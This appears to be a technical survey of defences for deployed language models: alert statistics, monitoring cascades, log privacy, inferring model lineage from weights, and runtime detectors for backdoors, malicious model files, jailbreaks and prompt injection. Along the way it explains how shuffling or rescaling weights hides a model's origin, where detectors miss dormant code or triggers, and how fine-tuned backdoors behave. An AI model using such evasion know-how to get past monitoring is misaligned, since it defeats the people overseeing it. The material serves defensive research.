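The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to surveillance under the name "base-rate trap":

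$$\text{share of alerts that are real}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+q(1-\pi)}$$

Here, $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $s$ is the share of attacks the detector catches, and $q$ is the false-positive rate. Even if the detector caught all 20 attacks, just under 2% of flagged requests would be real attacks. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to about 15%. When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms helps reviewers far more than raising the detection rate.

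A detector's test results can be misleading if attacks were common in the test. In *StepShield* (2026), one agent monitor caught 95.4% of the bad cases and had a false-positive rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alerts were correct when 8.1% of the cases were bad. If those detection and false-positive rates stayed the same but only 20 in a million requests were attacks, about one alert in 2,900 would be real.

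Longer tasks make false alarms more likely. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the chance that a monitor flags a safe sequence at one or more steps. If a monitor checks 50 steps of a harmless task and has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has nearly a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

#### Adding a second check

The service could send its 1,018 alerts to a slower, more accurate detector. Suppose this second detector flags 90% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the harmless requests.

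| Arrangement | Requests examined at the last stage | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 1,000,000 | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Second check confirms 1% of false alarms | 1,018 | About 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Second check confirms 50% of false alarms | 1,018 | About 16 | 500 | 3% |

If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the first arrangement takes about 85 hours of work a day and the second about two. The second misses roughly two more attacks, because an attack must set off both detectors.

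The last row shows what can happen if the detectors make similar mistakes. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), their detection rates and false-positive rates multiply only if their errors are independent. Giving the same model two different prompts doesn't make the errors independent, since both versions tend to fail on the same inputs. The paper describes the result as "one detector with extra latency". A second check that uses different evidence, such as tool calls rather than text, should do better.

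Large AI companies use this arrangement because it also saves compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a first classifier read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second model that used roughly three times as much compute. The system used 5.4 times less compute than running a single large classifier on everything, although a newer second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold saving. A later version replaced the first classifier with a simple calculation on the main model's activations and flagged 0.05% of live traffic, which would still be 500 flags a day at a million daily requests.

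*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on the scores from a detector that needs little compute. The detector decides the clear cases, and a language model examines those that score between the thresholds. Engineers can widen or narrow this band to suit their budget.

### What monitoring costs

A check that must finish before the customer sees an answer adds a delay, which varies greatly with the method. Min and colleagues found that their detector reduced processing speed by less than 0.1%, because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed. Asking a second language model about every step of an agent's work is much slower. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, fixed rules first select the pending actions that a language model should examine, and only those actions have to wait. The language model does not examine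 actions that the rules miss.

Logs can also take up a lot of storage. If each request and its answer take 20 kilobytes, a million requests a day add about 7 terabytes a year. Agent logs are larger, since one task can involve dozens of model calls, each with a long history. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing identifiers, hashes and labels in the main log, with pointers to the full content.

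Monitoring is hardest to reconcile with privacy. A customer may give the assistant a home address, or explain a return by describing an illness. Attackers then have a reason to target the log, and staff may be tempted to misuse it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include insiders who misuse logs among the attackers a company should plan for, and recommend access controls, separation of duties and a record of who has read what. Sending the logs to an outside monitoring company may also break the shop's own privacy policy.

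By default, OpenTelemetry records no instructions, messages or answers. It suggests recording them directly only where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules that apply. For busy live services, it recommends a separate store with its own access controls. Any reduction in what the shop keeps leaves an investigator with less evidence.

| Remedy | What an investigator loses |
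|---|---|
| Record no content | The refund call is visible, but not the text that caused it |
| Remove names, addresses and account numbers | Links to affected customers, and perhaps the address to which an attacker sent data |
| Keep only a hash of each message | The ability to read an unknown attack. A hash can only confirm an exact match with known text |
| Keep a random 1% of conversations | Most rare attacks. With 20 separate attacks, the chance of keeping even one is about 18% |
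| Delete content after 30 days | Evidence of anything that comes to light later |
| Keep content in a restricted store | Time, while staff obtain permission |

Keeping full content in a restricted store for a fixed period preserves more evidence than keeping it only for conversations that a detector flagged, though the shop then has to protect the store. Keeping only flagged conversations protects most customers, but it discards the evidence of every attack that the detectors missed. If researchers announced a backdoor in the shop's model in September, the shop would want to search months of old messages for the trigger, but it would have deleted the unflagged ones.

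### What practitioners watch

Naveed and colleagues reviewed sources that most often describe monitoring operating performance (speed, errors and cost), shifts in input data, safety, and shifts in a model's outputs. The safety category includes attacks, but the overall emphasis is on keeping a service reliable. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers, which are data preparation, the path from input to output, the agent's steps, the servers, and the application that uses the results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. A company that monitors only its model's answers and its servers could easily miss an altered document or an unusual tool call.

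The evidence that these products work is thin. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Coverage of generative AI is weaker still, because 46 of the 50 sources on it come from outside academic publishing and 33 are websites for tools.

The most common complaint, in 31 sources, was the difficulty of finding which component had caused a problem. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills followed, in 30. Naveed and colleagues recommend identifiers that follow a request through retrieval, model calls and tools, and tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to check whether the monitoring can trace them. With such identifiers, the shop could trace its refunds to the altered document that caused them. If the fault were in the weights, the shop could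 trace it only to the model version, and would then have to find out where that model came from.

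## How model ancestry is recorded and inferred from weights

Suppose an investigator uses the shop's logs to trace a run of bad answers to one version of its model. The shop's developers made that version by fine-tuning a model that another company had already fine-tuned from Qwen-7B. The fault could have entered at any of these stages, so the investigator needs to know which models came from which.

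### The lineage graph

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing public models as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a model at one point in its training, and each edge runs from a parent to a model made from it. The graph has no cycles because a model can't be its own ancestor. A merged model has several parents, so the graph isn't always a tree. The proposal covers only changes to weights. An investigator should add distillation, since a student model can pick up bad behaviour from its teacher's answers.

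| Edge | What the developer does | Details to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the parent's weights further on new data | Training settings |
| Adapter training | Freezes the parent and trains a small set of extra weights | The adapter's own hash, and whether anyone has folded it into the parent's weights |
| Compression | Stores weights with fewer bits (quantisation) or sets some to zero (pruning) | Method, and number of bits or share removed |
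| Merging | Combines the weights of several parents | Every parent, its share and the merging method |
| Distillation | Trains a student on a teacher's outputs | The teacher's version, and the prompts and answers |

Every edge should also record the parent's hash, the versions of the data and training code, the date, and who ran the job. If the parent's hash is missing, the date still shows whether the job began before the tampering. If the parent turns out to be clean, the problem may have come from the data or the training code.

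A company can keep these details in a model registry, a database of the models it has trained or approved. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a parent in the optional `base_model` field of the model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the field takes one name, or a list of names for a merge. The site infers whether the relationship is "adapter", "merge", "quantized" or "finetune", unless the uploader sets it. None of these covers distillation. The field contains the parent repository's name but no hash or commit, so if an attacker replaced a parent's files for a week, it wouldn't show which children came from that week's files.

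Many uploaders leave the field blank, so *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combines several metadata fields to build its graph. It draws edges from child to parent, the opposite direction to the atlas, so anyone joining the two graphs would have to reverse the edges in one of them.

Even a well-documented model can have a long ancestry. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) found 409 upstream items for Olmo 3 Instruct, an open language model, with chains up to eight steps long. Some of these chains pass through models that judged synthetic training data. Across all the models it traced, only 7.3% of the 9,112 connections were based solely on Hugging Face cards.

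### Comparing weights when the record is missing

If the record is missing or doubtful, an investigator with both models' weights can compare them. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two separately trained models end up with very different weights even if their answers are alike. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found that the distance between two models' weights closely follows the number of steps between them in the family tree.

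LoRA, a popular way to train adapters, leaves a more specific trace. It restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank, meaning the change can go in only a few independent directions. If an investigator subtracts one model's weight matrices from another's and finds a rank of 16 where thousands were possible, the models are almost certainly related. They could be parent and child, or two LoRA children of the same parent.

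Comparing every weight is slow, and a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes. The tool samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. It calculates the blocks' positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so it samples the same positions in models of the same shape. It uses these samples and some smaller lists of weights to build a fingerprint with four kinds of signal.

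#### Cosine similarity of sampled weights

The most direct signal treats the two samples as long lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and measures whether they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for separately trained models. It stays high after ordinary fine-tuning and most compression. For example, a copy of Mistral 7B compressed to about four bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

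Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat cosine similarity between weights without retraining the model. The neurons within a layer have no natural order, so they can shuffle the neurons and rearrange the next weight matrix to match. The model gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. Thakur and Khoury (2026) did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models in *Training Leaves Traces*, and cosine similarity lost over 93% of its signal.

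#### Standard deviations across layers

The tool calculates the standard deviation of the weights in the same kind of matrix in every layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. It then measures the correlation between two models' curves. Bin Adil and Aamir list this signal as surviving fine-tuning, long further training and merged adapters.

A high correlation alone can be misleading because unrelated models often score between 0.3 and 0.7. An investigator needs to know the usual range before judging a result. A 2025 dispute over the ancestry of Huawei's Pangu model centered on this measure.

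Shuffling neurons doesn't change a matrix's standard deviation, but rescaling the matrix does. In some parts of a model, a thief can double one matrix and halve the next without changing the model's answers. Bin Adil and Aamir are more cautious and treat the signal as unreliable after any deliberate rearrangement of the weights.

#### Normalisation vectors

Normalisation layers keep the numbers passing through a model at a steady scale. Each has a short list of adjustable weights, typically a few thousand, so a tool can read them all. Cisco's open-source *Model Provenance Kit* joins each model's lists end to end and compares two models by cosine similarity. The weights change little in fine-tuning, and Bin Adil and Aamir judge that they also survive heavy training. However, developers usually start all these weights at 1, so even unrelated models can have similar lists, and this signal also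 needs a baseline from unrelated pairs.

#### Singular-value spectra

Multiplying by a matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The amounts of stretch are the matrix's singular values, and the full set is its spectrum. Shuffling or rotating the weights changes only the rotations, so the spectrum stays the same. If two models have matching spectra but a low cosine similarity, one may be a disguised copy of the other. But rescaling changes the spectrum, and Thakur and Khoury's spectral baseline failed completely when they rescaled the weights.

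Matching spectra may also come from a shared training recipe. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports closely matching spectra in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, models of different sizes from the same series. Its method uses the overall size of the singular values in each layer to separate unrelated models, models in one series, and models with a common base. To distinguish close relatives, it also compares the directions in which each layer stretches its input. An investigator looking for copies of tampered weights shouldn't count matching spectra within a series as evidence of copying.

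#### A signal that shuffling and rescaling leave unchanged

Thakur and Khoury avoid both disguises by multiplying two matrices together. In each layer, $W_{\text{in}}$ carries numbers into a set of hidden neurons and $W_{\text{out}}$ carries them out again. If $P$ is a shuffle, a thief replaces $W_{\text{in}}$ with $PW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}$. The product doesn't change, because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$:

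$$(W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})(PW_{\text{in}})=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$$

Doubling one factor and halving the other likewise leaves the product unchanged. Separately trained models develop similar patterns along the product's diagonal, so the method subtracts the diagonal's average before comparing models. It works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width.

#### Reaching a verdict

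Tools combine several signals because each has a different weakness. Both *modelDNA* and Cisco's kit omit any signal they can't calculate or give it a neutral value, so a missing measurement doesn't count for or against a match. Cisco also leaves out tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) cites StableLM and Pythia, which share a tokenizer but no weights.

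*modelDNA* reports a match only at a probability of at least 0.90 and labels results between 0.50 and 0.90 inconclusive. Its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship. That priority makes sense in a copyright dispute, but someone searching for a backdoor should test the inconclusive models too. They should also check why a tool found no match. For example, *modelDNA* could not line up the layers of SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so it returned "no match".

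### Taking a merge apart

A merge resembles each of its parents, and an investigator may want to know how much of a tampered model went into it. Most merging methods calculate each new weight as a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something close to it. Let $y$ be the merged model's sample, $x_0$ the sample from the parents' shared base model, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the samples from two parents. The shares $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ add up to one:

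$$y=\alpha_0x_0+\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2,\qquad \alpha_0+\alpha_1+\alpha_2=1$$

The equation applies to the samples as well as the full models because every sample comes from the same positions. Least-squares regression can estimate the shares by finding the values that minimize the total squared error.

In practice, an ordinary regression gives unreliable shares. Parents fine-tuned from one base are so alike, often with a cosine similarity above 0.99, that the calculation can trade one against another with hardly any effect on the fit. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by using the fact that the shares sum to one. Replacing $\alpha_0$ with $1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2$ and rearranging gives:

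$$y-x_0=\alpha_1(x_1-x_0)+\alpha_2(x_2-x_0)$$

Each bracket now contains only what fine-tuning changed. Separate fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so their contributions are much easier to tell apart.

Consider models with just three weights. The base is (1, 1, 1), the parents are (1.1, 1, 1) and (1, 1.1, 1), and the merge is (1.06, 1.04, 1). The parents' cosine similarity is about 0.997. Subtracting the base leaves:

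| Model | Weights | After subtracting the base |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | (1.1, 1, 1) | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| Second parent | (1, 1.1, 1) | (0, 0.1, 0) |
| Merge | (1.06, 1.04, 1) | (0.06, 0.04, 0) |

The merged model contains 0.06 of the first parent's change of 0.1, which is a share of 0.6, and 0.04 of the second parent's change, which is a share of 0.4. The base model's own share is zero.

If rounding changes the merge's last weight to 1.01, a regression on the original numbers that doesn't require the shares to sum to one gives 0.5 and 0.3 to the parents and 0.21 to the base. A regression that subtracts the base first and requires the shares to sum to one still gives the parents 0.6 and 0.4, and leaves the extra 0.01 as an error that neither parent explains.

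Not all merging methods take an exact average of the parents' weights. Some discard part of each parent's changes at random, or resolve conflicts between parents weight by weight. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that this mostly adds error without biasing the estimated shares, and their tool recovered the published shares of one such three-parent merge to within 0.011. The tool can also fit each layer separately, which helps with merges that use more of one parent in the early layers and more of another in the later ones.

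The regression will find some mixture even if the model isn't a merge, so the tool also calculates what fraction of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it adds the others. An exact merge scores close to 1. A sibling fine-tuned from the same base can reach about 0.25 by chance, so the tool reports a merge only if the score is at least 0.30. The three-parent merge scored below that threshold, so the tool did not report a merge, although its estimated shares were nearly correct.

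The investigator also has to supply the candidate parents, and the regression can't find a tampered model that isn't on the list. In one test where the true parent was missing, the regression assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent, which reflected distant ancestry rather than a merging recipe.

### Comparing models through their outputs

The shop can't compare weights if a provider keeps them private, but it can send the same prompts to two models and compare their outputs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that work this way. Model Provenance Testing measures how often two models predict the same next word or word fragment, then checks whether they agree more than a set of unrelated models do. PhyloLM uses similarities between outputs to group many models into a family tree, but the tree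 has no root and doesn't identify any model as another's ancestor.

Before choosing each piece of text, a model calculates a score for every possible next piece. These scores give more to compare than the text alone. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint from the company VAIL that uses them. VAIL feeds each model the same fixed input, approximates its response with a simpler linear calculation, and compares measurements of that calculation across models.

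Output tests can miss a relationship between models if fine-tuning has greatly changed one model's answers. They can also find a resemblance between unrelated models that learned from similar data. An investigator might use an output test to decide which suppliers to question first.

### Telling the parent from the child

A similarity score between two models is the same in whichever order they are compared, so it can't show which one is the parent. Upload dates are a useful clue, but someone may have uploaded a copy of the parent long after the child appeared.

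Horwitz and colleagues infer direction from unusually large or small weights. They calculate the kurtosis of each layer and add up the results:

$$k=\sum_l\frac{E[(w_l-\mu_l)^4]}{\left(E[(w_l-\mu_l)^2]\right)^2}$$

Here $w_l$ is the weights in layer $l$, $\mu_l$ is their average, and $E$ is the average over those weights. The fourth power gives extreme weights a large influence. In the experiments, $k$ rose during broad initial training and fell during fine-tuning for a particular task. If two related models differ by fine-tuning, the one with the higher $k$ is therefore probably the parent. An algorithm then looks for the tree that keeps the total distance between parents and children small and mostly matches the parent-to-child directions inferred from $k$.

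The investigator has to know what kind of training took place, because further training on broad data can raise $k$ again and reverse the answer.

Ogawa and colleagues infer direction without seeing the weights. Their method needs the probability that a model assigns to a text the investigator supplies, usually expressed as a logarithm, the log-likelihood. Fine-tuning on maths problems raises the log-likelihood of those problems and their solutions, and later descendants tend to keep some of that increase. For each task, the method calculates the average change $\delta$ from a possible parent $f$ to a possible child $m$. It then scores the pair:

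$$s(f\to m)=\delta_{(1)}-\max\left(\delta_{(2)},|\delta_{\min}|\right)$$

The largest change is $\delta_{(1)}$, the next largest is $\delta_{(2)}$ and the lowest is $\delta_{\min}$. A true parent should differ from its child by one fine-tuning task, so one change should be large and the others close to zero.

Suppose model A is a base model fine-tuned on maths, model B is A fine-tuned on translation, and model C is the base model fine-tuned only on translation.

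| Possible parent and child | Change on maths | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base → B | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C → B | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The method correctly ranks A above the base as B's parent and rejects B as the parent of A. But C also scores well, because B looks just like C with maths added. A ranks higher only because translation produced a larger change than maths. If the sizes were reversed, the method would rank C above A.

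The investigator also needs a list of the tasks, examples of each, and access to every model in the family. The method doesn't handle merges. In tests on small families with a known base model, it identified the right parent for 74% of models when given the actual training examples, and for 56% when given similar ones. That may be enough to choose which link to investigate first, but not to rule out the others.

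Sometimes a supplier names a model's parent, and the claim needs to be checked. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider thieves who hide a model's parent and people who falsely claim to have made it. Their method subtracts the child's weights from the alleged parent's and adds the parent's weights from before it was trained, which produces a third model representing what fine-tuning changed. If the claim is true, the behaviour of the child and the third model on test inputs should together account for the parent's behaviour. The check works only if someone kept the parent's starting weights.

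### What ancestry tests cannot establish

No method of comparing weights can detect distillation, because a student that starts from fresh random weights inherits none of its teacher's. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled models scored almost the same as unrelated ones. Output tests may detect a resemblance but can't reliably identify its source. Chang and colleagues found that Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights resembled Alibaba's Qwen models more than chance would predict in behaviour, but not in weights. Training data generated by Qwen could explain this, or differences between the two sets of models they compared could.

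The provider of a closed model can also limit what its interface returns. If the interface returns only text, neither VAIL's fingerprint nor the log-likelihood method will work.

Finding a common ancestor doesn't show that a flaw was passed down, so the investigator still has to test each descendant for it.

### Cisco's definition of derivation

People tracing a model's descendants first have to agree on what counts as a descendant. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if its developers started from another model's weights, not if they only used the same architecture or code.

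Cisco offers a broader definition in its *Model Provenance Constitution*. Two models are related if one was made from the other by further training, distillation, exact copying, or a transformation such as compression or merging. Any chain of these steps also counts. Cisco excludes models that share only an architecture, a tokenizer or a training goal. It also excludes different sizes in the same family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. As evidence of a relationship, it accepts the developer's documentation, direct checks of the weights, or outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

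Cisco's definition of provenance includes distillation, which fits awkwardly with its statement that provenance is about weights. Thakur and Khoury would call a distilled student unrelated to its teacher, but Cisco would call them related, so a negative weight test can't rule out a relationship under Cisco's definition. Chang and colleagues add that formal distillation counts but training on synthetic data from another model currently does not, a thin distinction because both can involve learning from another model's answers. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's bill of materials could list synthetic-data generators and teacher models along with base models, which would preserve the information whatever definition people use.

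Cisco's own tool doesn't fully follow the definition either. Under the Constitution, similar architecture is insufficient evidence, yet the tool's scoring rules can return "Confirmed Match" from architecture alone, before comparing any weights. Chang and colleagues used only the tool's weight-based score in their study, and an investigator should do the same.

When the evidence is unclear, Cisco labels two models independent. It reasons that a false link could lead to an unfounded accusation or security alert, while other checks should catch a missed link. During an incident, though, the only other check may be the same investigator working through the same list of suspect models, so a model that may be related to a backdoored one should stay on the list until someone has tested it.

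## Controlled tests of runtime detectors

A runtime detector checks a suspect model by watching what it does as it runs. In a controlled test, researchers run the detector on cases they have already labeled as attacks or harmless, so they can count both the attacks it misses and the harmless cases it wrongly flags. A company running a live service usually can't count both, because it doesn't know about the attacks that went unnoticed.

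### Running a model file to find malicious code

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which looks for malicious code in model files. It loads each file on an isolated machine, gives the model a made-up input and records the system calls that follow. It runs before the model is deployed, so a model hub or a company's security team could use it to screen files.

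It is hard to tell which system calls came from the model. Loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of calls, many from the framework (the library that loads and runs the model), the graphics card's software and other packages, and they all look alike to the operating system. ModelShield therefore wraps the framework's loading and running functions in code that gives each operation an identifier. A probe in the core of the operating system attaches that identifier to every system call the operation makes. New threads and processes inherit the identifier, so system calls can still be traced to the operation if a model file opens a command shell that then starts another program.

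ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 attack patterns. Most patterns are a series of steps, and where the steps involve different files or connections, ModelShield also checks that they belong together. For example, a framework might read a network settings file to look up an address, then separately connect to a server to download weights. A detector that checked only for a file read and an open connection could misclassify this as data theft. ModelShield reports theft only if the program then sends roughly as much data as it read. Ali and Case cite an earlier method that checked for suspicious system calls without this context, and 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms.

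ModelShield was tested on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that another research group had published with its own tool, PickleBall. Most of the competing tools are static scanners, which read a file without running it and typically look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. DynaHug, like ModelShield, runs the model. The times in the table come from a separate, larger scan.

| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Median time per model |
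|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | Not measured |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 2.3 seconds |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 0.07 seconds |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 0.06 seconds |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 2.5 seconds |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 3.5 seconds |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 12.3 seconds |

ModelShield was the only tool with no false alarms, but it caught only 56% of the malicious files. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% would have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms in 252 files, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. Ali and Case report no run with the identifiers switched off, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from tracing system calls to the model and how much from the strict patterns.

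Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, one was mislabelled and contained no malicious code, four were defective, and 23 ran but did nothing harmful, mostly just printing text. The other nine are more worrying. Four were written for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux, and five needed software packages that weren't installed. ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case installed the packages.

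ModelShield caught 47 of the 56 files (84%) that remain after excluding those that were mislabelled, defective or inert. The remaining misses show the main weakness of this approach, which is that malicious code waiting for a certain date, input or type of machine may stay dormant during the test and make no suspicious system calls. A static scanner can still find the code in the file, so Ali and Case recommend using both.

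The researchers also tried 29 published ways of disguising malicious code. ModelShield detected all of them, while the best static scanner, ModelAudit, detected 19. ModelShield did so well because disguising code doesn't change what it does when it runs. But the test suited ModelShield, because the researchers chose attacks that produced visible behaviour.

### Scanning 145,000 public models

Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged six of these and part of a seventh.

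Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real malware. One was presented as a Qwen2 language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10 kilobytes. When loaded, it gave a remote attacker a command line on the user's machine. People had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield found it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers.

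Most of the rest look like tests rather than attacks. At least 31 of the 41 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, which suggests that security researchers uploaded them to Hugging Face to see whether scanners would detect them.

Among the static scanners, ModelScan detected 29% of the same 41 models, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Judging by their names, several of the models were built to get past ModelScan or PickleScan, so those two would probably do better on a more typical sample. Fickling did far better than on the earlier files because nearly half of the 41 were plain files in Python's "pickle" format, which it can read. It can't read many of the archives that contain such files.

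ModelShield's own score on these models is 100% by definition, because it was used to select them. To look for models it had missed, Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Two of the others crashed before their malicious code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing harmful with it. Eight cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they show that the count of 41 is too low.

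Checking the faster scanners' 565 flags also took staff time, since someone had to inspect about 70 models for each malicious one. ModelShield needs more computing time instead. It finished 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day, so scanning all 145,000 would take one copy about a month.

Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August. They checked 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two they considered real malware. ModelShield found one of these within an hour of its upload, but people had already downloaded it 126 times. In both scans, they found real malware in roughly one model in 100,000.

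### Measuring changes between a model's layers

ModelShield wouldn't normally catch a backdoor hidden in a model's weights. A language model that gives a false answer when its input contains a trigger can make the same system calls as one that answers correctly. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, the detector by Min and colleagues, looks for such behaviour in the model's activations.

The detector calculates how much the activations at the prompt's last token (4,096 numbers per layer in Llama-3-8B) change from each layer to the next. These changes are fairly regular on ordinary inputs. Min and colleagues expected a trigger or an injected instruction to alter the model's processing and cause unusual jumps.

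The detector scores each layer's change with the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, then combines the scores into one that accounts for which layers tend to vary together. Several small deviations can therefore add up to an alert even if no single layer's change is very unusual.

Min and colleagues scored each of their 200 harmless examples against a standard calculated from the other 199, then set the threshold so that about 10% of the examples scored above it. A request that scores above the threshold gets a fixed fallback message instead of an answer.

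#### Results on backdoors

The researchers fine-tuned known backdoors into four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each of seven kinds of trigger with two hidden behaviours, giving negative answers and refusing to answer, which made 14 backdoors per model. Without a defence, the triggers worked at least 97% of the time on average.

| Model | Triggered requests that got through | Same, without one excluded backdoor | Harmless requests flagged |
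|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | None excluded | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | None excluded | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |

Min and colleagues left one backdoor each for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B out of their headline results because the fine-tuned models behaved as if triggered even on clean inputs, so there was little difference to detect. About 77% of triggered requests got through in these cases. The exclusion is fair for studying the method, but someone checking an unknown model couldn't make it, so the second column is a better guide for them. However, a model that misbehaves all the time should be easier to spot in other ways.

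Another method, CleanGen, let through 1.3% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 4.2% for the layer detector with the faulty model excluded. But it let through 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B, and it needs a trusted clean copy of the model running alongside, which doubles the graphics memory required. An investigator who already had a trusted copy might use that copy instead of the suspect model.

#### Results on jailbreaks and prompt injection

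The same method also worked on ordinary models without backdoors. It caught 92–100% of jailbreaks that told the model to play an unrestricted AI and 62–100% of those with a softer role-play, but it also flagged 13–22% of harmless requests. LLMScan, a competing detector trained on labelled jailbreaks, separated attacks from harmless requests at least as well on every model. However, it took about 5 to 25 seconds per prompt, which is far too slow for most chat services, while the layer detector causes almost no delay.

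To test a prompt-injection detector, Min and colleagues took 100 email tasks and 100 programming questions and made copies with instructions hidden in them. Each pair differed only in the injection, so the detector couldn't succeed just by telling emails from other kinds of text. It caught every injection that asked for an unrelated task, such as replying in cipher, and all malicious code hidden in emails. When the code was hidden in programming questions, where code is normal, detection ranged from 43% on Llama-3-8B to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. False-positive rates were 13–19%.

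These rates are too high for a detector that blocks requests. At 15%, the shop's assistant would block about one in seven harmless customer messages. A company could instead use the score to choose which requests to send to a slower check.

The calibration examples also have to resemble the requests the model will receive. A general set didn't work for email or programming questions, so the shop would need 200 of its own customer messages that it knew were harmless. It would probably have to recalibrate if it gave the assistant a new kind of work.

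The layers where the jumps occurred may also help an investigator. Jailbreaks tended to cause the largest jumps in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors in later ones. There were many exceptions, and nobody has tested whether this pattern can identify an unknown attack.

### Detectors built by companies that serve models

AI companies have more examples to learn from and can train detectors for particular kinds of misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Reflection AI built to find people using its Beam model for cyberattacks. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents.

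In a test on 6,282 other conversations, 45% of which contained something harmful, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. The two were nearly equal at detecting whole conversations that contained harm, with the probe catching 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6% at similar false-positive rates. The probe's main advantage was therefore in finding the harmful part of a conversation, which matters to an investigator with a 100,000-word transcript.

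In 28% of harmful conversations, the probe raised its first alert after the first harmful passage, by which time an agent might already have run a command. In another 6%, it raised no alert.

The false-positive rate depended heavily on the kind of harmless conversation:

| Test data | Harmful conversations or requests caught | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All test conversations | 94.1% | 5.4% |
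| Simulated attacks and harmless tasks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Conversations from deployed systems | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Conversations from the security firm Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Single requests from a public benchmark | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | None included | 0.56% |

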